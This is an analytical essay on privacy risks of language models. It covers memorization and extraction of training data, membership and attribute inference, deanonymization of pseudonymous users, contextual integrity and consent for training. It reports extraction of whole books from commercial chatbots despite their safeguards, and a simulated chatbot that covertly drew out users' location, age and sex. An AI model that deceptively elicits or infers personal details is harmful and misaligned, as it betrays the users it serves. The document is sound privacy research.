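Training on later text can undo the small changes a passage makes to a model's weights, so the model is more likely to memorize a passage that recurs during training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this by training pairs of models on the same text. For one model in each pair, they also inserted extra material, including invented biographies, between 1 and 256 times.

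A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on a corpus of 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography. It could then supply a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy if the questioner already knew most of the others. Accuracy was much lower when the questioner had only a name. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus five times as large. A model with 1 billion parameters needed more copies than the larger model, perhaps because larger models have more room to store details.

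Timing also affected memorization. When Wei and colleagues inserted the material only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of it than when they spread it throughout training.

*Beyond Disclosure* lists rare and unique sequences among those that models memorize more. A model has to store an unusual surname or a case number to predict it, whereas it can predict a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language. The greatest risk is probably with a string that is rare in the language but frequent in the data, such as an email address at the foot of every message its owner sends.

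### Famous books

The most dramatic results come from Cooper and colleagues, who tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced the book almost perfectly. The table shows how much of that book, and of a less famous novel, *Sandman Slim*, consists of passages that each model would complete word for word at least once in 100 tries.

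| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on both books. An average over many books doesn't show the difference between these two. For Llama 3.1 70B, the extraction rate was about 0.6% across random passages from the same collection of nearly 200,000 books.

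Commercial systems have safeguards against this, but they do not always work. In 2025 tests, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

These figures don't measure the risk to the patient. Famous books like Harry Potter are quoted constantly and exist in many copies online, and few private messages have nearly as many copies. Wei and colleagues have some evidence that the number of copies matters more than fame. When they controlled how often passages from old books appeared, their smaller model memorized popular and obscure books about equally, and their larger one memorized popular books only slightly more.

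### Private individuals

Contact details are the easiest personal data to test for memorization, because a program can check them against the training text. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the Pile, a public training set. Given the text before each one, Pythia-6.9B, a research model trained on the Pile, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was about 20% for email addresses and 3% to 5% for phone numbers.

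Maricato ran a similar test on the same model with 500 documents, adding a control to exclude addresses that the model produces whatever text comes before them. A document counted only if the model produced its email address or phone number after the matching text and not after unrelated text. By that standard, the model leaked contact details from 83 documents (16.6%). The rate was 35.8% for code and 12.1% for ordinary prose.

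Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, doubt that such results show memorization. If the preceding text gives a person's name and employer, a model may guess the email address from the usual pattern. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, mostly where the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When they excluded prompts with strong hints, the rates fell to almost zero.

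Maricato's control doesn't fully answer this objection, since unrelated text would remove the hint along with the memory. But hints can't explain everything. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test whose prompts named nobody. Across 5,000 replies, GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, which included the emails of staff at Enron, the failed energy company. The two sides also used different models and training sets. Guessing probably inflates the rates for email addresses, but models do memorize some of them.

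The risk is greater when developers train a model further on a small, sensitive collection. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) considers an attacker who has the training text with only the personal details blacked out. After additional training, such an attacker could exactly recover 40.5% of email addresses, up from 1.4%, and 28.9% of phone numbers, up from 0.3%. These are upper bounds, since few attackers would have so much of the text.

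The study closest to the patient's situation is *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026). They further trained an existing 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices, with the names left in. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much the person asking knew.

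Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, got almost no verbatim text and learned nothing reliable about sensitive diagnoses. But when they knew the details in an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice), 95.9% of outputs contained verbatim text from that patient's notes. The outputs also separated patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV the score was 0.82. Ronaghi and colleagues compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not used to train the model, to rule out lucky guesses.

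The study may overstate how much private information would typically leak. About 36% of the matching text was boilerplate, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient did not have. The researchers also chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and kept their names in the notes, to see how bad leakage could get. But doctors often copy text from one note into the next, and this repetition encourages memorization. Removing names may not be enough to protect patients. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a sequence of diagnoses, drugs and procedures can be distinctive enough to identify someone by itself.

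### Detecting that a record was used

Membership in a training dataset matters most when everyone in it has the same private trait. If a developer trains a model only on the records of people with epilepsy, anyone who shows that a patient's record was included learns the patient's diagnosis. Showing that a message was somewhere in a web crawl reveals much less.

Membership inference attacks are usually weak against large models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to make one of the best known methods as strong as they could. Under realistic conditions, the chance that it ranked a random training record above a random outside one stayed below 0.7. Morris and colleagues predict that a simpler attack would do no better than chance on the average record in today's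 large models, because developers train them on so much data.

Some earlier successes were illusory. Maricato notes that a program scored 0.97 on a popular benchmark without using the model, because the texts inside and outside the training set used different words.

Repetition increases the risk here too. In the largest model that Wei and colleagues built, a basic attack scored 0.54 on biographies that appeared once, 0.90 on those that appeared 16 times, and a perfect 1.0 on those that appeared 64 times. An average score can also hide a few badly exposed people, so it offers little reassurance to a patient with an unusual record.

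### From confidence to publication

These findings support a moral argument against some kinds of training. The patient shared a message on the condition that only certain people would see it. A developer trained a model on the message, and the model can now reproduce it for people the patient never meant to tell. Making a text available to anyone who asks amounts to publishing it, so the developer has published something the patient said in confidence, even if nobody at the company intended to.

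The premise about confidentiality holds for a message to a doctor, and arguably for one to a chatbot. It is weaker for a post on an open forum, where the patient accepted that strangers would read it, though perhaps only strangers who came to talk about epilepsy.

The model probably can't reproduce the message if the message appeared once among trillions of tokens, but it quite possibly can if the message was in a record the developer used for further training. The developer can't tell in advance which messages will be exceptions. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, followed models through training and found that they kept memorizing some email addresses and forgetting others, partly by chance.

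The premise about access depends on how a model is deployed, and a company that releases a model's weights can't take them back. Ahmed and colleagues mention a German copyright ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorized text inside a model can be an infringing copy. If the same reasoning applied to information shared in confidence, releasing the weights would be a disclosure before anyone queried the model. European data protection regulators face a related problem when they decide whether a model is anonymous.

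The step from availability to publication is the hardest to defend, because extraction can be very unlikely or depend on what the person asking already knows. In Ronaghi's study, the model revealed little to anyone who lacked the appointment details. Hayes and colleagues would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the records they correctly identified as training data.

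But the argument still works without the word "publication", because contextual integrity condemns disclosure to even one wrong recipient. An employer, a relative or a clerk may well have seen an appointment reminder. The narrower argument is that training can pass confidential information to people whom the norms of health care exclude. This is a strong objection to releasing a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues built. It shows only a small risk from a general model trained on the message once, but the developer must still justify that risk.

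### A model that repeats nothing

Some people conclude, conversely, that a model that repeats none of its training data raises no privacy question. This has some appeal, because if a model learns from thousands of records that a certain drug often stops working after two years, it has learned nothing that identifies any one patient. Doctors learn from their patients in much the same way. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between useful generalization about a population and harmful leakage about an individual.

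A model can also reveal a fact without repeating the original wording. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore counted a diagnosis as disclosed even if the model only paraphrased it or implied it by mentioning a medication. Wei and colleagues could still retrieve personal details from models trained on reworded versions of the same biography. With many repetitions, training on paraphrases made their larger model better at answering from a name alone than training on exact copies did.

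An attacker may be able to tell that a record was in the training data even without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 records that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data. It was right about 713 of them, but the researchers could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability. Morris and colleagues built some models on which membership inference scored 0.97 but extraction failed every time.

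A claim that a model repeats nothing from its training data can only mean that it has repeated nothing in the tests so far. Borkar and colleagues found that a model could start producing an email address it had trained on earlier after it trained on similar addresses. In some of their settings, this accounted for as much as a third of memorization. When they removed the text that overlapped with 177 such addresses from the later training data and trained again, the model produced only 10 of them. A developer who trains a model on new data after testing it therefore has to test it again, including for the old data.

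Even if a model passes every test of this kind, the developer may have had no right to the patient's message, as in the earlier case of the stolen medical records. The model may also infer private facts that nobody wrote down.

### Filtering, deduplication and unlearning

One remedy is to remove personal data before training. Subramani and colleagues built filters for contact details that outperformed the best comparable ones, and ran them on the Pile. They estimate that about 12.6 million of the 16.4 million email addresses flagged were real. For phone numbers without a country code, the filter flagged about 1.28 million strings, of which only about 278,000 were real, so a developer who deleted them all would mostly delete part numbers and other harmless digits. Their check didn't measure how many contact details the filters missed. Such filters also look only for strings with a fixed format,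 so they would miss a sentence about a drug that stopped working.

Developers also remove duplicates, which should help if repetition causes memorization, but the evidence is mixed. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates thoroughly and found that, with enough data, models completed passages from their training set no more often than passages they had never seen. But Maricato detected no reduction in leaked identifiers when models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, possibly because deduplication deletes repeated documents, while a person's email address can appear in many different ones. Morris and colleagues also measured an average over all text, whereas Maricato looked for exceptions.

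Wei and colleagues recommend two further precautions: diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. The second conflicts with common practice, because developers tend to train on web data first and add users' conversations or a company's records at the end, when the model is most likely to retain them.

Removing data after people object is harder still. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, using each to try to erase some of the inserted biographies and book passages while keeping the others. All three weakened the model's memory of the material to be erased, but none reached the target, and all damaged similar material that should have been kept.

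The most reliable method is to delete the data and train again from the start, which is very expensive for a large model. Even this can expose other private data. Borkar and colleagues found the email addresses that a model would reveal, deleted them from the data used for its additional training and repeated that training. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

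Adding people had a similar effect. A model trained on the full set of addresses revealed 283 of them, compared with 57 for a model trained on half the set. Some of the increase came from people who were already in the data, whose addresses became about 7.5 times as likely to come out in one comparison. These experiments used fairly small models and only email addresses, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and data. But the results are a problem for any scheme that lets each person decide about their own data, because one patient's choice to join or leave can expose another patient who made no new choice. Maricato concludes that developers should turn to differential privacy.

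## Inference: learning private facts that were never disclosed

Filtering, unlearning and retraining protect only people whose information is in the training data. Suppose another patient has never written the word "epilepsy" online. Over a year, the patient uses a pseudonym to post about giving up driving for six months, leaving a concert when the strobe lights started, and feeling drowsy on a new tablet. Someone gives the posts to a chatbot and asks what illness the author has. The model answers that the author probably has epilepsy. The developer finished training the model before the patient wrote the posts, so the model can't have memorized them.

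This is attribute inference, which means deducing an undisclosed fact about a person from other information. As Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization*, memorization can expose only what was in the training data, while a model can draw inferences from any text that someone gives it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attack formally. An attacker puts a person's text t into a request P(t), and a model M returns a guess ŷ for each attribute a:

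M(P(t)) = {(a₁, ŷ₁), …, (aₖ, ŷₖ)}

The attacker wants as many correct guesses as possible. The model already has general knowledge about seizures, driving rules and drugs from its training, and the patient's own posts supply the other information it needs to guess.

Inferring a fact is different from finding it in the text. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to help write an email requesting sick leave. The chatbot makes inferences if it draws conclusions about the user's health, job and relationship with the manager, but not if it only records the request. Monteiro and colleagues note that earlier privacy research sometimes used "inference" for both.

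### Profiles from ordinary comments

Staab and colleagues ran the best-known early test. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labeled them by hand for eight personal attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. The labeling took about 112 hours. They then asked nine language models to guess the same attributes from the comments alone, and scored the guesses against the 1,066 labels that the human readers were fairly sure of.

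GPT-4, the strongest model tested, matched the human label 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Its 86.2% accuracy on location is more striking because it had to name a place rather than choose from a list. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

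These scores measure agreement with careful readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. About a quarter of the labels were at the easiest level, where the text tends to state the fact directly. But GPT-4 did well on harder cases too, and it had less information than the readers, who could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

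"Beyond Memorization" (Staab et al., 2023) simulated a chatbot that chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts, so the figure may not hold for real people.

### Putting names to pseudonyms

An inferred diagnosis is more dangerous when it can be linked to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they could check the results without exposing anyone who was hiding their identity. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles and gave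 a summary of each to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues then compared language models with an older method on larger collections. The older method adapts an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by looking for rare items in common. The table shows the share of people each method could match when 99% of its matches had to be correct.

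| Task | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match users of one Reddit film forum to their posts in others | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones | Close to 0% | About a third |

The figure for film forums is low because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places, which gave the models little information. When Lermen and colleagues required 90% of matches to be correct, the models found 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

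These rates probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. A person who links a LinkedIn page to an account has little reason to be careful about what they post there, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had redacted and published. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists, and nine of the names appeared to be right, though the researchers had to judge this by hand.

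Memorization could explain part of the success, because Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most models' training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that memorization can't be the whole explanation, because letting the model reason for longer raised the LinkedIn result from 36.0% to 45.1%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much memorization contributed.

### Weak defenses

Staab and colleagues removed personal details from the comments with a commercial tool, which deleted every place, date, organization and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. It could miss indirect clues, so a comment with "Melbourne" deleted could still reveal the city by mentioning a "hook turn". On the hardest labels, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, although there were at most 20 of these.

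Models could also refuse such requests. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused 10.7% of them, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none, though many of Google's refusals may have been triggered by other sensitive topics in the comments. Lermen and colleagues suggest better refusals, monitoring by AI companies and limits on bulk downloads from forums. They are pessimistic about detecting misuse, because most users who ask a model to summarize a profile or compare two texts have innocent reasons.

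Researchers have given inference relatively little attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 43.6% with the exposure of users' chats. Only 5.8% dealt with attribute inference, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about a person. Mireshghallah and Li conclude that the field has its priorities wrong. The counts alone can't establish that, since a neglected problem may also be a small one, but the experiments on Reddit and Hacker News suggest that inference is not a small problem.

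Some of the newer defenses help only with a person's own messages. For example, Mireshghallah and Li describe a browser extension that uses a small model on the user's computer to flag personal details before the user sends a prompt. The extension can't protect the patient with the pseudonym, because someone else gave the posts to the chatbot.

### The data chain

To judge these inferences using contextual integrity, we must first decide which norm governs a fact that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum addressed this question in her 2019 article with the metaphor of a data chain, modeled on a food chain. Data derived from other data sits higher on the chain. For instance, the retailer Target inferred from purchase records which of its customers were pregnant. The purchases were lower-order data that Target already held, and the pregnancies were higher-order data that the customers had not disclosed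 to it.

Companies often defend such inferences by saying that customers gave up the records in exchange for a service, so the company owns them and may draw any conclusions it likes. On this view, the norms for lower-order data also apply to the higher-order data inferred from it, so a shop that is allowed to know that a customer bought vitamins is also allowed to know that she is pregnant.

Nissenbaum answers that the inferred fact needs its own assessment, however it was produced. If the norms allow Facebook to learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook violates them by inferring it from the user's friendships. She compares this to a fertilizer bomb, which can't be defended by pointing out that each ingredient is harmless. Similarly, an employer who infers from someone's public posts that they have epilepsy has obtained a diagnosis, so the norms for diagnoses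 apply.

She doesn't claim that every purchase of vitamins must be as confidential as a pregnancy. But a society may decide to restrict lower-order data once it learns what the data can reveal or make possible. Americans supported limits on the use of Social Security numbers after criminals used them to steal identities.

Some laws already cover inferred facts. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy regulating inferred identities in AI systems*, European regulators hold that a health condition predicted from shopping habits counts as health data, and California's privacy law expressly includes inferences in its definition of personal information.

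Nissenbaum's answer also narrows the gap that *What's Privacy Good for?* found in the theory. Contextual integrity can cover an inferred fact as long as the fact means something to people. This includes even categories that marketers invent, such as "rural everlasting", a data broker's label for older, less educated rural people with low net worth. No established norm covers this group, so an evaluator would have to rely on the moral assessment.

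### Signals without a meaning

The theory is harder to apply at the bottom of the chain, to what Nissenbaum calls data primitives. These are raw signals such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, a GPS coordinate or a reading from a motion sensor. The same pulse might come from ordering a pair of shoes or searching a medical site for syphilis. People have views about who may learn of the search, but not about who may receive the pulse. Norms apply to information that people understand, so they do not seem to cover bare signals.

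Temperature, light and motion readings can show where people are in a building, and someone who also has a list of offices can infer more. Yet a manufacturer of "smart" controls for large buildings told computer scientists that privacy had no place in the design, because the system handled only these readings. Nissenbaum mentions another project that used smartphone signals, including movement and reaction times, to predict whether the owner had an impulsivity disorder.

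She thinks it would be wrong to wait until someone turns the signals into a recognizable fact and causes harm. She proposes instead that companies open their methods of deriving facts to inspection, answer for the results, and bear the burden of proving that the results are harmless and meet people's expectations. These are principles rather than a procedure, and she says she has no clear set of recommendations.

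The burden of proof seems fair for companies that profit from inference, because they have a good idea of what their data can reveal. It is much harder to apply to an honest designer who can't know what a later model will infer from the readings. Nissenbaum does not resolve that case. She and several colleagues have worked on adding the origin of data to the theory, for use when the information type no longer gives enough protection.

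Restrictions on lower-order data remain worthwhile because what people reveal still affects what others can infer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* challenges the assumption that AI can infer "everything from everything", which underlies the view that protecting particular kinds of information is now pointless. The experiments don't support such a strong assumption. GPT-4 was wrong about income more than a third of the time, and Lermen and colleagues could match few people who had revealed only one shared interest.

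### Which inferences people accept

If inferred facts need their own norms, people's reactions are some evidence of what those norms might be. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented a survey of 598 people at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, which Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize. Respondents read short scenarios in which an AI system produced information about a person. The scenarios differed in the type of information, its recipient (an advertiser, a government agency, a technology firm or a medical team) and whether it concerned the person's present, near future or distant future.

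Respondents judged it more appropriate to pass on inferences about the present than predictions of the distant future, especially when the information concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of outputs about the present. Shore Ingber and Andalibi call this dimension "data distance" and suggest that law and privacy theory should account for it. None of contextual integrity's five parameters covers it directly, though an evaluator could treat "has epilepsy" and "will develop epilepsy by sixty" as different types of information.

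The survey can't fully explain the preference. People may object to distant predictions because these predictions seem less reliable, or because they could close off choices the person hasn't yet made. All the scenarios also gave the output a public-interest purpose, so respondents might have been less accepting of commercial uses.

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own conversations. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and were mostly curious rather than upset. Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the chatbot company, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside apps that could act on the inference. Contextual integrity would predict this, since the inference was the same and only the recipient and its use had changed.

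Participants didn't welcome every inference they considered accurate. They thought 23 of these 166 inferences were of no use to the system. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. The sample was small and all participants already used the product regularly, so other people may be less comfortable with such inferences.

### Who is responsible for an inference?

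Suppose the patient's employer gives the pseudonymous posts to a chatbot, which infers the patient's name and epilepsy. The employer learns of the epilepsy without the patient knowing, just as if a doctor had disclosed it. The same objections apply, except that patients who hear of the case would have reason to avoid forums rather than doctors. A wrong guess could just as easily lead to someone losing a job. The employer's query is therefore a prima facie violation and is likely to fail the assessment.

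The training is harder to blame than the query. A developer could have taught the model about epilepsy from medical textbooks, and describing a drug's side effects in a textbook wrongs no patient. Lermen and colleagues observe that their models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would use. The employer chose to target the patient, decided to ask and received the answer. These facts suggest that the main wrong was the employer's query.

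But the employer would probably never have paid an investigator to spend hours on one employee's hobbies and holidays. Pseudonymous users were safe largely because identifying them took so much work, and developers removed that protection by selling a cheap substitute for the investigator. A developer that knows this shares the responsibility if it releases the model without reasonable safeguards, even if every document in the training set was harmless and it did nothing wrong by training on them.

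Training a model is itself wrong when its purpose is to make an inappropriate inference. A retailer that trains a model on purchase records to find pregnant customers has done wrong before anyone queries the model. The model may also expose people other than those who supplied the records. One of Nissenbaum's examples of movement up the data chain is finding a pattern in one group and using it to learn about people outside the group. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* similarly argues that mundane data about others can reveal sensitive facts about anyone, in ways that are hard to foresee or contest. In such a case, both the training and each later use need to be justified.

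*What's Privacy Good for?* would shift attention to how personal data is used and which of the resulting harms privacy can prevent, partly because it finds that contextual integrity misses many modern harms. It reports a survey of 400 students about harms such as manipulation and discrimination. Focusing on harm makes it easier to explain why a discriminatory employer does wrong. But an employer who learns the diagnosis and never acts on it may have caused no harm that this approach could count, even though many patients would still feel wronged.

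### Can limits on training prevent inference?

There is a strong argument that norms about training data can't prevent such inferences. To infer a patient's epilepsy from their posts, a model needs the posts and some general knowledge. The person asking supplies the posts, so removing them from the training data doesn't prevent the inference. The general knowledge is in encyclopedias and textbooks, which contain no private information about the patient, and no privacy norm would keep them out of training. A developer could therefore respect every norm about training data and still produce a model that infers the diagnosis. Differential privacy doesn't block the inference either, because it limits what a model reveals about individual records but allows it to learn facts about groups.

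This argument is persuasive for conclusions that a well-read person could draw, such as linking hook turns to Melbourne. It is weaker for patterns that exist only in large collections of personal records, such as the reported link Nissenbaum mentions between buying premium birdseed and being a good credit risk. A company could not have discovered that link if norms had kept purchase records out of its analysis. Limits on training can therefore prevent some inferences, at least until someone publishes the pattern and it becomes general knowledge.

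Defenders of limits can also reply that developers should restrict a model's purpose as well as its training data. A hospital could train a small model only to spot dangerous drug combinations, and that model could not profile anyone from forum posts. The Reddit results give this some support, because models with greater general ability made more accurate inferences. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the attributes right, compared with 66% for the largest. Mireshghallah and Li also describe Sophon, a training method that makes a model harder to adapt to tasks its developer didn't intend.

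Narrowing a model's purpose lowers the risk from that model and gives an evaluator a definite context to examine. It does nothing about the general-purpose models that employers can already use, and narrowing those enough to prevent inference would remove much of what makes them valuable. Technical limits may also make companies feel entitled to more data. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian argue in *You Still See Me* that privacy-preserving techniques have enabled companies to extract more data, and new kinds of it, under cover of complying with the law.

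## Consent as the test for training use

A developer could accept every limit on inference and still train on the patient's message without asking. Many people think the developer may do so only if the patient agrees, whatever the norms of the setting and however rarely the model repeats what it learned.

### Authority over one's own information

Consent changes what other people may do, as when it turns a trespass into a visit. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) describes it as a social act in which one person empowers another, for instance by giving up any moral objection to what the other then does.

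*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces the idea of consent through medicine. Ancient Greek writings advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients, and doctors long chose treatments on the assumption that they knew best. Medical ethics gave more weight to the patient's own decision after the Nuremberg Code, a response to the medical atrocities of World War II. A surgeon now needs consent even for an operation that would help the patient.

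The surgical case shows that someone can wrong a person without harming them. Suppose a developer trains on the patient's message without asking, and the model never reveals anything about it. Tests for memorization would find no problem. The consent view explains why the patient might still object, since the developer used something that was the patient's to give or refuse.

The view also handles disagreement well because it lets each patient decide. One patient may be glad to help build a model for epilepsy while another does not want to take part, and any single norm will disappoint one of them. Societies have had little time to develop norms for model training, but the view still gives an answer because patients can already agree or refuse.

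### What valid consent requires

Clicking "I agree" isn't always enough. Bioethicists ask whether the person was capable of deciding, had adequate information and chose voluntarily. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) breaks the European rules into separate conditions, which come to roughly this:

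- The person knows what they are agreeing to.
- They agree to specific uses of the data.
- They can refuse without suffering for it, and the request isn't bundled with other terms.
- They can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

A hospital can meet most of these conditions for an operation, but a developer that wants to train a general-purpose model has more trouble.

### Uses that nobody can list

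Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings to narrate audiobooks. The resulting model could also imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice, though the actor agreed only to audiobooks. The patient is in a worse position, because the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't name even the main uses in advance.

A defender of consent can answer that people may knowingly agree to open-ended uses, as patients do when they donate tissue to biobanks for research nobody has planned yet. But a biobank usually has an ethics committee that reviews each later study, so donors rely on it to rule out uses they would have refused. Chatbot users rarely have anything similar. Asking them for consent again later is also difficult. Pistilli and Trevelin note that companies that deploy a model often lack access to its original training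 data, so they can't tell whose consent they would need.

India's data protection law addresses part of this problem by treating training as a separate purpose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that collected data for something else needs fresh consent to train on it, unless a statutory exception applies. The patient would then learn that training was planned, but not what the model would do.

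### Agreeing without reading

Even a clear explanation helps only those who read it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI, and varied whether they could opt in and whether they could read how the training would work. Most opted in, and most chose not to read about the training.

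Participants who opted in without reading played much like those who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they wanted the AI to learn to do the same. In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief and detailed explanations. People spent about as long on the detailed ones as on the brief ones, which suggests that they read a smaller share of the detailed text.

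Players in a money game have less to lose than someone describing an illness, so people may read more carefully when the data is sensitive. Those who chose to read may also have differed from the others to begin with. Still, the results make it hard to treat opting in as evidence of an informed decision. They also fit what Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox, in which a notice short enough for most people to read leaves out details that matter.

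Many patients sign surgical forms without reading them. Nissenbaum argues that they can do so because they trust the safeguards behind the form, including doctors' training, professional duties and hospital oversight. A chatbot's terms have much weaker safeguards behind them, so the comparison with surgery doesn't show that people who leave the terms unread have only themselves to blame.

### Other people in the message

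The patient's message might mention a sister who also has seizures. The patient can agree to share their own diagnosis, but the sister never saw the terms. Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp makes such disclosures especially likely, because anyone in a group chat can summon it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that the assistant can read only messages that mention it and direct replies to them. But one member's question to it about another's health still goes to Meta, which may use it for training. When the paper appeared, users couldn't opt out of that use.

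Getting consent from everyone a message mentions is impractical, and requiring it would be too strict. People often discuss their relatives with doctors and friends without asking permission. But the norms of those conversations also limit what the listener may do with the information. A patient's consent to training can remove the patient's own objection, but not that of a sister the message mentions. Training can also expose people the message doesn't name. In experiments, adding some people's email addresses to the training data made a model reveal other people's addresses.

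### Taking consent back

Consent to training is harder to withdraw than to give. A developer can leave a person's data out of its next model, but current unlearning methods don't reliably remove it from the weights of a model already trained on it. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent once a model has been trained on their data.

People can validly consent to irreversible things, such as surgery or publishing a memoir, and under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But they need to know that a decision is irreversible when they make it. A settings page that describes training as a switch users can change at any time may mislead them, because the switch affects only future training.

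### Opt-in, opt-out and changed terms

Most chatbot companies presume that users agree to training on their conversations. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default. The table compares four companies' arrangements.

| Company | How users learn of the choice | If they leave the settings alone |
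|---|---|---|
| Apple (Siri AI, from September 2026) | A setup screen with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now" | Apple doesn't use their requests for training |
| Anthropic (Claude, from August 2025) | A pop-up with an "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already on | Anthropic may train on new and resumed chats |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | A switch in the settings, already on | OpenAI may train on their chats |
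| Meta (Facebook and Instagram in the EU, from May 2025) | An email or a notification in the app | Meta may train on their public posts |

Apple's arrangement is the closest to the consent view. The company had assured customers that it didn't need their data to train its AI, but reversed this position with iOS 27. Tsai (2026), in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*, quotes a report that Apple still collects the same kinds of data from people who opt in, but now uses them to train its general models as well as Siri and dictation. Apple asked again when only the purpose had changed, as specific consent requires. It also discloses that "review personnel" may examine the data, though someone who taps "Share" on a setup screen may not know this.

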